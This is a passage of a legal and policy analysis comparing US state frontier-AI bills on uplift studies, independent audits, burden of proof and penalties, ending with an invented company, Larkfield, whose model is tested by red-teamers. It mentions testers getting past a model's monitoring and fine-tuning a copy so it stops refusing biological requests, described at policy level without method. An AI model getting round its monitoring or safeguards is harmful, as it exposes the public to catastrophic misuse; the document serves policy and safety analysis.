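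SB 53's exclusion is easier for developers to use than SB 1047's in one case and harder in another. If somebody has already posted the full protocol on an obscure foreign-language forum, SB 53 might exclude a model's translation of it. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to show that an ordinary person could reasonably have found and read the original. But SB 1047 allowed developers to count information available from smaller AI models as public. Under SB 53, information from any foundation model doesn't count, so a company can't use the exclusion merely because a free chatbot gives the same instructions.

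The original RAISE Act had no exclusion for public information. A developer could still have argued that repeating well-known facts did not materially enable an attack.

#### Other software

An attacker might cause harm by connecting a model to a protein-design program. SB 1047 excluded that harm if the model did not materially contribute to "the other software's ability" to cause or enable it. The exclusion would have applied if the model had only tidied up the program's output.

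The wording is less clear if the model chose which designs to run and explained the results to the attacker. The developer could have argued that the program was just as capable without the model. The state could have answered that the program was useless to this attacker until a model operated it. SB 53 avoids this problem because its test is whether the model materially contributed to the harm itself. Its exclusion is therefore largely redundant, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

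#### The developer's own acts

For a harm to count, the final SB 1047 also required the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model to have caused or materially enabled it. A company would not have been responsible under the bill if an attacker had read its research papers and trained a separate model. But because the list included storage, a harm could count if the attacker had stolen a poorly protected model that the company never released.

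SB 53's main definition similarly lists development, storage, use and deployment. An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act included a developer's "creation" of a model, but the version that passed covered only use, storage and release. A developer might therefore have argued that the original act didn't cover harm a model caused during training.

### What an uplift study could show

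An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without a model. Suppose the developer in the virology example recruits 400 volunteers without laboratory training and asks them to write a protocol for making a harmless virus. It divides them at random into four equal groups, and independent virologists judge the results without knowing which group produced them:

- with only a search engine, 4 of 100 volunteers write a usable protocol;
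- with a small AI model below the laws' computing threshold, 10 do;
- with a rival's frontier model, 35 do;
- with the new model, 38 do.

The importance of these results depends on the wording:

| Wording | Comparison it implies | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "significantly more difficult" without a covered model | Search engines, smaller AI models and human experts | 38 against 10 is strong evidence of a hazardous capability |
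| "caused or enabled" | None stated | The 38 successes may be enough by themselves |
| "caused or materially enabled", in SB 1047 | None stated, but the exclusion counts only what an ordinary person could get without a covered model | The help looks material, and few people could find the answer elsewhere |
| The original RAISE Act's rule on human attackers | An attacker without the model, and an attacker facing better safeguards | The help looks substantial, but the developer must also test whether safeguards reduce it |
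| "materially contribute" with "expert-level assistance" | None stated for the contribution; a human expert for the quality of help | The contribution looks material, but the developer must also compare the model's work with an expert's |

The hardest disagreement is over comparisons with a rival's model. A company that compares its model only with its rival's would find a difference of three volunteers, which could easily be due to chance, and might conclude that releasing its model changes nothing. The February text expressly ruled out this comparison. The later texts restrict it when a developer argues that the information was already public, but the word "materially" still allows a developer to raise it.

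The choice of volunteers matters too. The New York State Senate's description of the RAISE Act mentioned models being able to help novices, which suggests testing people without training. A graduate student in biology might gain less from basic explanations but be the only volunteer able to use the model's advanced ones. An average across 100 people could also hide a large benefit to one unusually capable person, who might be the most dangerous attacker.

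Such a study measures planning on a harmless task, so it can't establish that volunteers could make a dangerous virus in a laboratory. It also can't show whether a particular attacker needed the model. After a real attack, the attacker's notes, earlier failures and conversations with the model would be better evidence of that need, whichever side had to prove causation in court.

### Whether "materially" narrowed the duty

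Calvin wrote that the bill was not intended to override tort law, and he presented the August wording as a restatement of it. On this view, "materially" only confirmed how a court would have read "enabled" anyway. Few judges would have held that a model enabled a bioweapon attack if it had only corrected the attacker's spelling.

One reason to think the word narrowed the duty is that SB 1047 imposed duties before any harm occurred, so a court need not have assumed that "enabling" carried the limits of an injury lawsuit. Courts also tend to presume that legislators intend an added word to have some effect. Suppose the new model had helped only 12 of 100 volunteers, compared with 10 using the small model, and a larger study confirmed the difference. Under the June text, the developer would probably have had to consider whether two more potential attackers in every hundred made the risk unreasonable.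 Under the August text, it could have argued that such a small improvement was not material, even though each additional attacker might kill thousands of people.

The second argument fits the June and August texts better, though the practical difference would have been small. The change matters only when a model provides modest help, and the June text already limited developers' duties to unreasonable risks. "Materially" may not have narrowed the bill at all compared with the February text, whose "significantly more difficult" test would also have excluded small improvements.

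Calvin's account also omits the rule on intervening actors, the part of tort law most favourable to developers. New York's original act stated that an attacker's crime had to be foreseeable, but SB 1047 did not. A California court might have reached a similar result through the reasonable care standard, since a careful company can guard only against attacks it has some reason to expect.

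## Independent audits: who else must be convinced

A developer that runs an uplift study chooses the volunteers, reads the results and decides what they mean for the release. An independent audit gives part of that work to an outsider. The developer still produces the safety showing, but it also has to satisfy someone who can ask for the underlying records and who signs a report on them. The auditor may have to decide:

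- whether the developer followed its own safety plan;
- whether it complied with the statute;
- whether its model is safe enough.

The company that released a model skilled at finding flaws in industrial software did so after outside testers got past its monitoring in three of 20 attempts. An auditor checking whether the company followed its plan would confirm that it installed the monitoring, ran the tests and put the results before its committee, and would find nothing wrong. But an auditor judging the model itself would have to say whether three failures in 20 were acceptable when the model could help someone bring down a power grid.

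An audit of statutory compliance would find that the company did everything SB 53 required. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have had to form a view of the model to decide whether the company took reasonable care and whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

### Audit clauses before 2026

The final text of SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an auditor each year from 2026 to check its compliance with the bill's safety duties. The audit would have come close to a second opinion on safety, but it would not have delayed a release, because audits were required yearly, not for each model.

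New York's RAISE Act also required annual audits when legislators introduced it in 2025. Accounts differ on when they dropped the requirement, but the text they passed in June 2025, six months before Governor Hochul negotiated her amendments, did not contain it.

The audit clause in the July 2025 version of SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047's. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), auditors would have assessed whether large developers complied with their own safety protocols, and the Attorney General would have received the results. Wiener removed the clause that September. California bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots also lost their audit clauses, and by July 2026 the state had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

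### Illinois SB 315

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Senators began amending a dormant bill on 11 May 2026. By the end of the month it had passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

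#### What the auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and truthful statements. That section also requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the audit covers both the statute and the company's plan. It doesn't directly cover incident reporting or whistleblower protections, which are in other sections.

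The auditor does not have to say whether a model is safe, but the truthfulness duty can require it to check what the company says about safety. Suppose the company with the industrial-software model announces that its safeguards make a serious attack very unlikely. To check that this statement isn't materially false or misleading, the auditor has to look at the evidence for it and would find the three failures. If the company admits the danger instead, the auditor has no breach to report.

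The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also disclose the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest. "Substantially" leaves room for judgement, since missing one test out of forty might not matter unless it was the only test for biological weapons.

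The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These limits protect secrets that could be dangerous if leaked, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence to support its findings if the developer disputes them.

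#### What happens to the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The act entitles officials to see the report on request, but only with redactions. It also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

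A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An unfavorable audit carries no penalty in itself and does not stop the developer from offering its models. But it could give the Attorney General evidence that the developer broke its own framework, a violation that carries the same penalties. The act sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a careless report.

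A developer can comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois act if the state has designated that law as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". Read literally, this requirement is stricter than the Illinois act's own audit requirement, because an auditor can confirm that a company carried out its promised assessment without judging whether the assessment was any good.

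### The presumption in early versions of SB 813

California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, originally offered developers legal protection in return for certification. Under the version of 26 March 2025, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. If someone later sued over an injury or property damage, the developer could have used certification as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the rest of it is true. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) trace this clause through later versions. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield", and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described it as "civil immunity".

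By 1 May, McNerney had replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had exercised reasonable care (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). This means a court must assume the developer took reasonable care until the other side brings enough evidence that it did not.

Suppose a medical chatbot tells a man to take ten times the safe dose of a drug, and he sues the developer for the damage to his liver:

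- If the chatbot has no certificate, he has to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer would normally respond with evidence of its testing.
- Under the March version, the developer of a certified chatbot could have won by producing the certificate, even if its engineers had known about the dosage errors.
- Under the May version, the certificate would have led the court to assume that the developer had been careful, and the man would have had to overcome that assumption.

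The May version would have relieved the developer of having to explain itself. It would not have shifted the burden of persuasion to the man, who already had to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case. Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it, which puts pressure on the defendant to show what it did. A certified developer could have answered with its certificate instead. The man would then have needed evidence that the developer was careless despite the certificate, and most of that evidence would have been in the developer's and certifier's files.

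Supporters saw this protection as developers' reason to take part. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, which sponsored the bill, described the bargain in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Companies would voluntarily have an independent body certify that they met a heightened standard of care, and would get some protection from liability in return. Strict certifiers could have prevented injuries that a lawsuit would only have compensated, but if certifiers were lenient, injured people would have lost part of their case and gained little in return.

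The bill stalled in 2025, and Freedman told Axios that October that a new version would change the type of legal protection. The presumption was gone by 5 January 2026, judging by the summary of that day's text in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The analysis does not explain why, but the likeliest reason is opposition to the bill, which came from the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as well as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. Lawyers who represent injured people had an obvious reason to resist a presumption against their clients. But all four groups were still listed as opponents after the presumption was gone, so it can't have been the only objection unless they had not yet updated their positions.

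The Senate's fiscal staff had also warned that the presumption could make trials more complex and expensive. They thought it might encourage people to bring claims they otherwise would not have, which is hard to understand, since the presumption would have made those claims harder to win.

### What California enacted

The version of SB 813 that Newsom signed in September 2026 is much more modest. It requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law codifies one of the main recommendations of the governor's AI panel. But the law goes only part of the way, because no developer has to hire one of these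 auditors.

These organizations could judge whether a model is safe, but no Illinois auditor has to do so. The June 2026 text came closer to requiring that judgement. It would have created a state commission to write AI safety standards and consider whether a verification organization could confirm that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. The final law has no commission and mentions only the ability to assess risks. The organizations must report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but nobody has to publish their conclusions about a particular model.

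In a lawsuit over harm, an audit performed under "a standard identified under this chapter" is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 1047 used nearly the same words for its four factors of reasonable care. A jury in the chatbot case could hear about the audit and decide how much weight to give it. The audit could even help the injured man, if the auditor had warned the developer about dosage errors. But it isn't clear which standards the clause covers, because it originally referred to standards the commission would publish.

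California enacted Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. An earlier version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, covered only audits required by state statute. California had no statutes requiring AI audits, so that registry would have had no audits to cover at first.

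A registered auditor must give the developer a report on the results, any deficiencies, and whether the developer followed the internal safety standards covered by the audit. The report must also describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, which would expose a developer that withheld important records. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for violations and refer the case to the Attorney General. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

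| Text | Audit | What the auditor judges |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed | Required yearly from 2026 | Compliance with the bill's safety duties, including reasonable care |
| RAISE Act, as introduced | Required yearly | Compliance with the act |
| RAISE Act, as passed and as amended | None | |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Required yearly from 2030 | Compliance with the developer's own protocol |
| SB 53, as signed | None | |
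| Illinois SB 315 | Required yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the act's main section, including the developer's own framework |
| SB 813, as signed | Voluntary | The risks of the AI system |

AB 1405 is not in the table because it regulates auditors without requiring any audits.

### Independence when the developer pays

In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. AB 1405 has more detailed rules. Auditors may not examine systems they helped build, and people working on an audit may not seek a job with the developer during the audit. An auditor also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer on the subject of the audit.

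California weakened some of its rules during drafting. An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. A draft of SB 813 defined verification organizations as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the companies they assessed. The final law instead directs the agency to consider operational and management dependence, and whether financial relationships affect an organization's judgement. It allows organizations to accept payment at market rates.

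Even the strictest of these rules lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor that writes a harsh report may lose next year's contract. Financial auditors have the same problem, but a large accounting firm has thousands of possible clients, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation liked the voluntary approach of the bill's early version but urged caution about who certifies that companies are making a good-faith effort.

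Fathom argued that similar arrangements already work elsewhere, comparing verification organizations to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity frameworks, and LEED certification for green buildings. The first two comparisons are weak because both bodies write standards and leave it to others to check whether companies meet them. They show that experts outside a legislature can write useful rules, but not that an auditor will be strict with the company paying it. LEED is closer because it includes certification, but a mistaken certificate mostly wastes energy, which is a smaller harm than those frontier AI bills aim to prevent.

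Anthropic proposed a more direct solution in a June 2026 policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length. The government, or a fund that several developers pay into, would finance evaluators so that no evaluator depended on a single company. Evaluators would also be free to publish most of their concerns, including complaints about how the developer had treated them.

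### Auditing without settled standards

Industry groups said mandatory audits were premature. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for such complex work. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them and by what standards.

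The same two groups then opposed SB 813 when it would have created a commission to write those standards. The Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet objected that California's standards might conflict with those of other states. These complaints about the commission are reasonable and don't contradict the groups' earlier position, but a legislature that accepted both could neither require audits before standards exist nor set up its own body to write them.

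Supporters replied that the gap was a reason to act. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that advanced AI had no consistent testing requirements and no reliable standards for who was qualified to test it. It favoured a standing commission because standards written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, supported SB 813 and AB 1405 as complementary measures.

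How much the lack of standards matters depends on what the auditor has to judge. If a developer promises in its framework that two outside laboratories will test every model, an auditor can read the contracts, interview the laboratories and compare the test dates with the release date. Ordinary auditing methods are enough for that, but not for judging whether the laboratories' tests would have caught a model that helps people make pathogens. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which is workable for most of what its auditors must check, unless a framework's promises are so vague that nothing would violate them.

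The objection has more force against proposals that would have auditors judge safety itself. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would make licensed verification organizations check large developers' compliance twice a year and also assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's framework would have evaluators review a developer's risk report and say whether they disagreed with its overall risk estimate. In 2024, the company said that nobody yet knew what standards to test AI systems against, and that the way to find out was to try a testing regime and learn from it.

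Two competent evaluators might therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. If they publish their reasoning, other experts can judge who is right. But a developer that needs only a favourable conclusion can hire the more lenient one, and neither the Illinois act nor AB 1405 stops a developer from changing auditors after a bad report.

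## Who would have had to prove what in court

The state could have sued a developer despite a good audit, but in every version of the California and New York bills it would have had the burden of persuasion on the main safety duties. Descriptions of the bills can suggest otherwise. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* said that the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, "puts the onus on developers to anticipate whether their models could cause critical harm". That is accurate about who had to do the work before release, but at trial New York's attorney general would have had to prove that the developer had not done it.

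### The default rules

California's Evidence Code supplies the rules when a statute doesn't set its own. Section 500 gives each party the burden of proving every fact essential to the claim or defence it asserts. Section 115 sets the usual standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Under section 521, whoever claims that someone failed to take the required care must prove it. New York has no general evidence code, but its courts apply much the same rules in civil cases.

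None of the bills replaced these rules for the safety duties. If New York had sued under the original RAISE Act's release ban and the judge had found both sides' biologists equally convincing, the state would have lost and the developer could have kept offering the model. Under the drug statute, equally convincing evidence on both sides would keep a new drug off the market.

The state would have had to prove that an *unreasonable risk* of a catastrophe was more likely than not to exist, not that a catastrophe itself was more likely than not. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass casualties is unreasonable, a judge who is 60% sure that the chance is at least that high should rule for the state.

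Each bill's wording determined what the state had to prove, which could matter as much as who bore the burden of proof. Under the reasonable assurance standard, the Attorney General could have won by proving that a developer's plan did not justify confidence, without proving that any model was dangerous. Under reasonable care, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer was careless. Under SB 53, the Attorney General must prove that the developer broke its own framework, failed to file something, or made a false statement. The state bore the burden of proof even in the early versions of SB 1047, so people who say those versions shifted it are wrong about procedure, but the reasonable assurance standard did let doubt about a model count against its developer.

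### Points that developers would have had to prove

California courts generally require a party that relies on an exception in a statute to prove that the exception applies. This rule could have mattered under the February 2024 text of SB 1047, which exempted developers with a positive safety determination from most duties. If the state had sued a company for training a model without a safety protocol, the company would probably have had to prove that it had made such a determination. The Attorney General would then probably have had to prove that the determination was unreasonable, because the state would be making that accusation. So even this version, the closest to drug law, would have placed only part of the burden of proof on the developer.

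A similar exception in SB 53 protects false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A developer relying on it would probably have to prove both conditions. The original RAISE Act, as copied in AGORA, banned only false statements that a developer made "knowingly", so the attorney general would have had to prove what the developer knew. New York's amendments replaced that word with California's exception, which probably moved the burden on this point from the state to the developer.

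The only express reversal is in SB 53's rules on whistleblowers, which AGORA also reproduces. Suppose a safety researcher tells the Attorney General that her employer skipped tests, and the company dismisses her a month later. She must first prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. California already had this rule for whistleblowers in general. Its inclusion in SB 53 shows that the drafters knew how to reverse the burden, so it is hard to argue that they did so silently elsewhere in the act.

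SB 1047's only presumption in developers' favour concerned whether they had told employees about their rights. It was far narrower than the presumption of reasonable care that McNerney dropped from SB 813.

### What the paperwork would have done

The state can start a lawsuit against a technology company with very little evidence, since the company holds nearly all the records. The final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have given the Attorney General a large file before any suit began. It would have included:

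- the developer's safety and security protocol, in full on request;
- the auditor's report, also in full on request;
- a signed statement of compliance each year, with an assessment of the harms the model could cause.

The statement also had to describe how the signing officer had checked compliance, list the materials the officer had reviewed, and give contact details for any outsiders the developer had relied on. An Attorney General who suspected a violation would have known which documents to ask for and which witnesses to call.

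This moved much of the work of producing evidence to the developer, but it did not change who would lose if that evidence was inconclusive. A company's documents are especially useful to its opponent because courts usually let a party use the other side's statements against it. A company that wants to rely on its own test report, however, normally needs a witness who can explain how the report was produced.

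The bill required developers to keep their test records but did not entitle the Attorney General to see them on request, so the state might have needed a subpoena. The duty to keep the records mattered because a subpoena could not produce records that a company had deleted. Failing to keep them would also have been a violation that the state could easily prove.

Another duty in SB 1047 would have helped the state prove causation. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a model's actions, and any critical harms that resulted, back to that model. After a cyberattack involving several AI systems, this could have spared the state a long dispute over which one wrote the code. SB 53 has no equivalent duty.

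SB 53 gives California's Attorney General less evidence to start with. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the act does not expressly let the Attorney General see the full versions of redacted documents. To get those, the state would probably need a subpoena like the one Bonta served on OpenAI. New York's original RAISE Act would have sent incident reports straight to the attorney general. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sends them to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider whether to pass them on but can decide not to.

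SB 53 also gives the state a simpler case to prove. If a company's framework promises two outside tests before every release, the Attorney General only has to show that one of them never happened, and needs no expert testimony about how dangerous the model was.

### Penalties and court orders

| Text | Maximum penalty | What the state can seek a penalty for | Court orders listed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
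| SB 1047, February 2024 | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour; 30% for later violations | Any violation | Injunctions only after harm or an imminent threat; full shutdown of a model without that condition |
| SB 1047, as passed | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for later violations | A violation that causes harm or poses an imminent threat | For any violation |
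| SB 53, as signed | $1 million per violation (cut from $10 million in September 2025) | A large developer's failure to publish, report, follow its framework or tell the truth | Only in whistleblower cases, at the employee's request |
| RAISE Act, as passed | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | Any violation of the safety and transparency duties | For any violation of those duties |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | The same failures as in SB 53 | None |

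Under the February 2024 text of SB 1047, a company with an inadequate protocol could have owed a large penalty even if its model had harmed nobody, but a court could not have granted an injunction against it until there was harm or an imminent threat. A separate clause let the court order a full shutdown of the model and did not mention that condition. Under the final text later that year, if there was no harm or imminent threat, a court could have granted an injunction but not imposed a penalty. The February text also said that an Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act "shall commence a civil action". The final text changed "shall" to "may", which let the Attorney General decide whether to sue.

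Under the final text, one injury or some damaged property could have triggered a penalty, even if it fell short of a critical harm. But the state would have had to prove that the *violation* caused it. If a company had neglected its cybersecurity and a customer had then misused the model through an ordinary account, the company would have owed no penalty for the harm, because the weak security would not have caused it.

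The state's best chance to act early might have been to request an injunction. It would first have had to show that it would probably prove a violation at trial. Under a 1983 California Supreme Court decision, if the law specifically provides for an injunction, a judge deciding whether to order a temporary halt should then presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A developer could have overcome this presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, which might not have been difficult if its main product was at stake.

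SB 53 provides for injunctions only in whistleblower cases, at the employee's request, but the Attorney General could probably seek them in some other cases under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a business practice because it violates another law, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. An order based on SB 53 alone could make a company publish its framework or keep its promises, but it could keep a dangerous model off the market only if the company had promised to hold such a model back.

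The penalty clauses in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller frontier developers also have some duties. In California, the state's main remedy against a smaller developer that neglects its duties may be the Unfair Competition Law.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53's enforcement "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. Before the September cut, SB 53 had also divided violations into tiers with different penalties. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still objected to a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and for enforcement to focus on material failures. The objection to the fine is weak because $1 million is a maximum, the amount depends on the severity of the violation,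 and even the maximum is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent only slightly more than the $100 million threshold on computing power would have faced a maximum of about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York chose the same amounts for its original act.

SB 53 limits the penalty for each violation, so a company that breaks many promises could owe more. The act doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company skips the same promised test for five models, the state could allege five violations, while the company could argue that it made one decision and so committed one violation.

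### Lawsuits by injured people

When Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, he ended one social media post with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). He was right that the bill created no new liability for harm a model causes, but it also left developers' existing liability in place.

None of these texts expressly let injured people sue over a breach of the safety duties. Both versions of the RAISE Act state that they create no private right of action. SB 1047 gave enforcement to the Attorney General, and California courts do not allow private suits under a statute without a clear sign that legislators intended them. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, but punitive damages would have required clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

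The Unfair Competition Law gives Californians an indirect way to enforce SB 53. Someone who has lost money or property because of an unlawful business practice can ask a court to stop the practice or return their money, but not to award damages. A developer would argue that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General alone. The act's text supports this only for the civil penalty, though no court has decided the question.

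People could also sue for negligence and use a violation as evidence. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant violated a statute and the violation injured someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way it was meant to prevent. The defendant must then prove that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. This shifts the burden of persuasion, but the shift comes from general California law.

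Suppose a company's framework promises to monitor accounts for attempts to make biological weapons. The company switches the monitoring off to save money, and an attacker uses the model to make a pathogen that kills 60 people. The victims' families can prove that the company violated its duty under SB 53 to follow its framework. The company would reply that SB 53 was meant to inform the public, and quote the legislature's stated intent "to create more transparency". The families have the better argument, because the act requires companies to follow their plans for reducing catastrophic risk as well as publish them. The company's argument would be stronger if its only violation had been publishing a document late. Even with the presumption, the families would still need to show that the company had a duty to protect them from the attacker.

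The presumption would have added little to SB 1047's reasonable care duties, since anyone who proved a violation of those duties would already have proved carelessness. It could have helped someone who proved a violation of a definite requirement, such as being able to shut a model down.

In New York, violating a statute that imposes a specific duty can establish negligence by itself, while violating a regulation is only some evidence of it. In a private suit, violating a duty in the amended RAISE Act could therefore be stronger proof of negligence than violating a rule written by the state's new AI office. Developers would object that using the act this way gets around the ban on private suits. Courts have sometimes accepted that argument, but the amended act also preserves existing rights and remedies.

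Injured people can use a company's safety documents in court even if the company hasn't violated a statute. The February text of SB 1047 anticipated this by including, among its factors for model jury instructions, whether following the protocol "might plausibly have avoided" the harm. The final bill would also have voided contract terms that required customers, in exchange for using a model, to give up claims arising from a violation or take on the developer's liability.

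California does restrict one use of these documents. If a company strengthens its framework after an accident, plaintiffs generally can't use that change to prove it was negligent beforehand. Without this rule, the company's lawyers might advise it to leave a weak framework alone until the lawsuit ended.

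## One model under every standard: a worked comparison

The differences between these texts are easiest to see when the evidence about a model is mixed. Take an invented company, Larkfield, with annual revenue above $500 million. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, using $150 million of computing power, and plans to host it on its own servers and offer access through accounts. Those figures bring Larkfield within the scope of every text compared here. The company's security is good, but a foreign intelligence agency could probably still steal the model's weights.

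Before release, testers make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous biological help from the model, and all fail. Larkfield then spends about $5,000 fine-tuning a copy so that it stops refusing, and the testers succeed in 12 of 40 attempts with that copy. In this example, the help is expert-level, would be hard for an attacker to find elsewhere, and could lead to mass casualties.

### What the test results show

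If each attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the upper bound after *n* attempts with no successes at roughly 3/*n*, which here is 3/300. The true rate could be far lower, even zero. A model with a rate above 1% would have succeeded at least once in 300 attempts at least 95% of the time.

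A bound of 1% per attempt is less comforting than it sounds, because attackers can try again:

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that all 300 test attempts fail | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10% |

A model that gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts would therefore pass Larkfield's test about three times out of four, yet someone who made 1,000 attempts would probably get that help. Larkfield might notice and close the account first, but the test did not measure that. The testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%.

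The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. If the testers had used only ten tricks and repeated each one 30 times, they would have learned little more than that those ten tricks fail. The upper bound on the share of such tricks that work would be about 26%.

Even if the attempts are independent, the bound covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried. Someone could still discover a new method next year that works half the time, despite the 300 failures.

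The fine-tuned copy gave dangerous help in 30% of attempts. With only 40 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in six to nearly one in two. At 30%, an attacker who tried five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The model evidently contains the dangerous knowledge, and its safeguards stopped the 300 attempts. A thief with the weights could remove those safeguards for $5,000, and Larkfield would have no account to close.

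### The answers under each text

The table applies the six texts to these facts. Its answers about release under the first four are judgements, because no court has interpreted those texts.

| Text | What must Larkfield show or publish? | May it release the model? | Who checks? | What follows if harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | It cannot rule out a hazardous capability, so it needs a protocol that gives reasonable assurance, and must certify compliance to the state each year | Doubtful | Larkfield itself; the Frontier Model Division reviews its yearly reports | For a violation, a penalty with a maximum of at least $15 million, damages, and possibly a shutdown |
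| SB 1047, June 2024 | A protocol whose test results give reasonable assurance about the model and its fine-tuned copies | Doubtful | The Division; from 2028, also an accredited auditor before release | The same as in February |
| SB 1047, as passed | A published protocol, reasonable care, test records and a yearly statement of compliance | Probably | A yearly auditor from 2026; the Attorney General | Up to $15 million if a violation caused the harm; damages and court orders |
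| RAISE Act, as passed | A published protocol, appropriate safeguards and test records | Probably | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Up to $10 million for a violation; court orders |
| SB 53 | A published framework and a truthful summary of its risk assessments | Yes | The Attorney General and the public; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Up to $1 million for each broken promise, false statement or missing report |
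| RAISE Act, as amended | The same documents, plus a disclosure statement | Yes, after filing the statement | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation of the same kinds |

### How much the fine-tuned copy matters

Under the California Legislature's February text, the 12 successes alone would have stopped Larkfield from making a positive safety determination, which had to account for expert fine-tuning. The 300 failures would have helped Larkfield only later, as evidence that its safeguards were reasonable.

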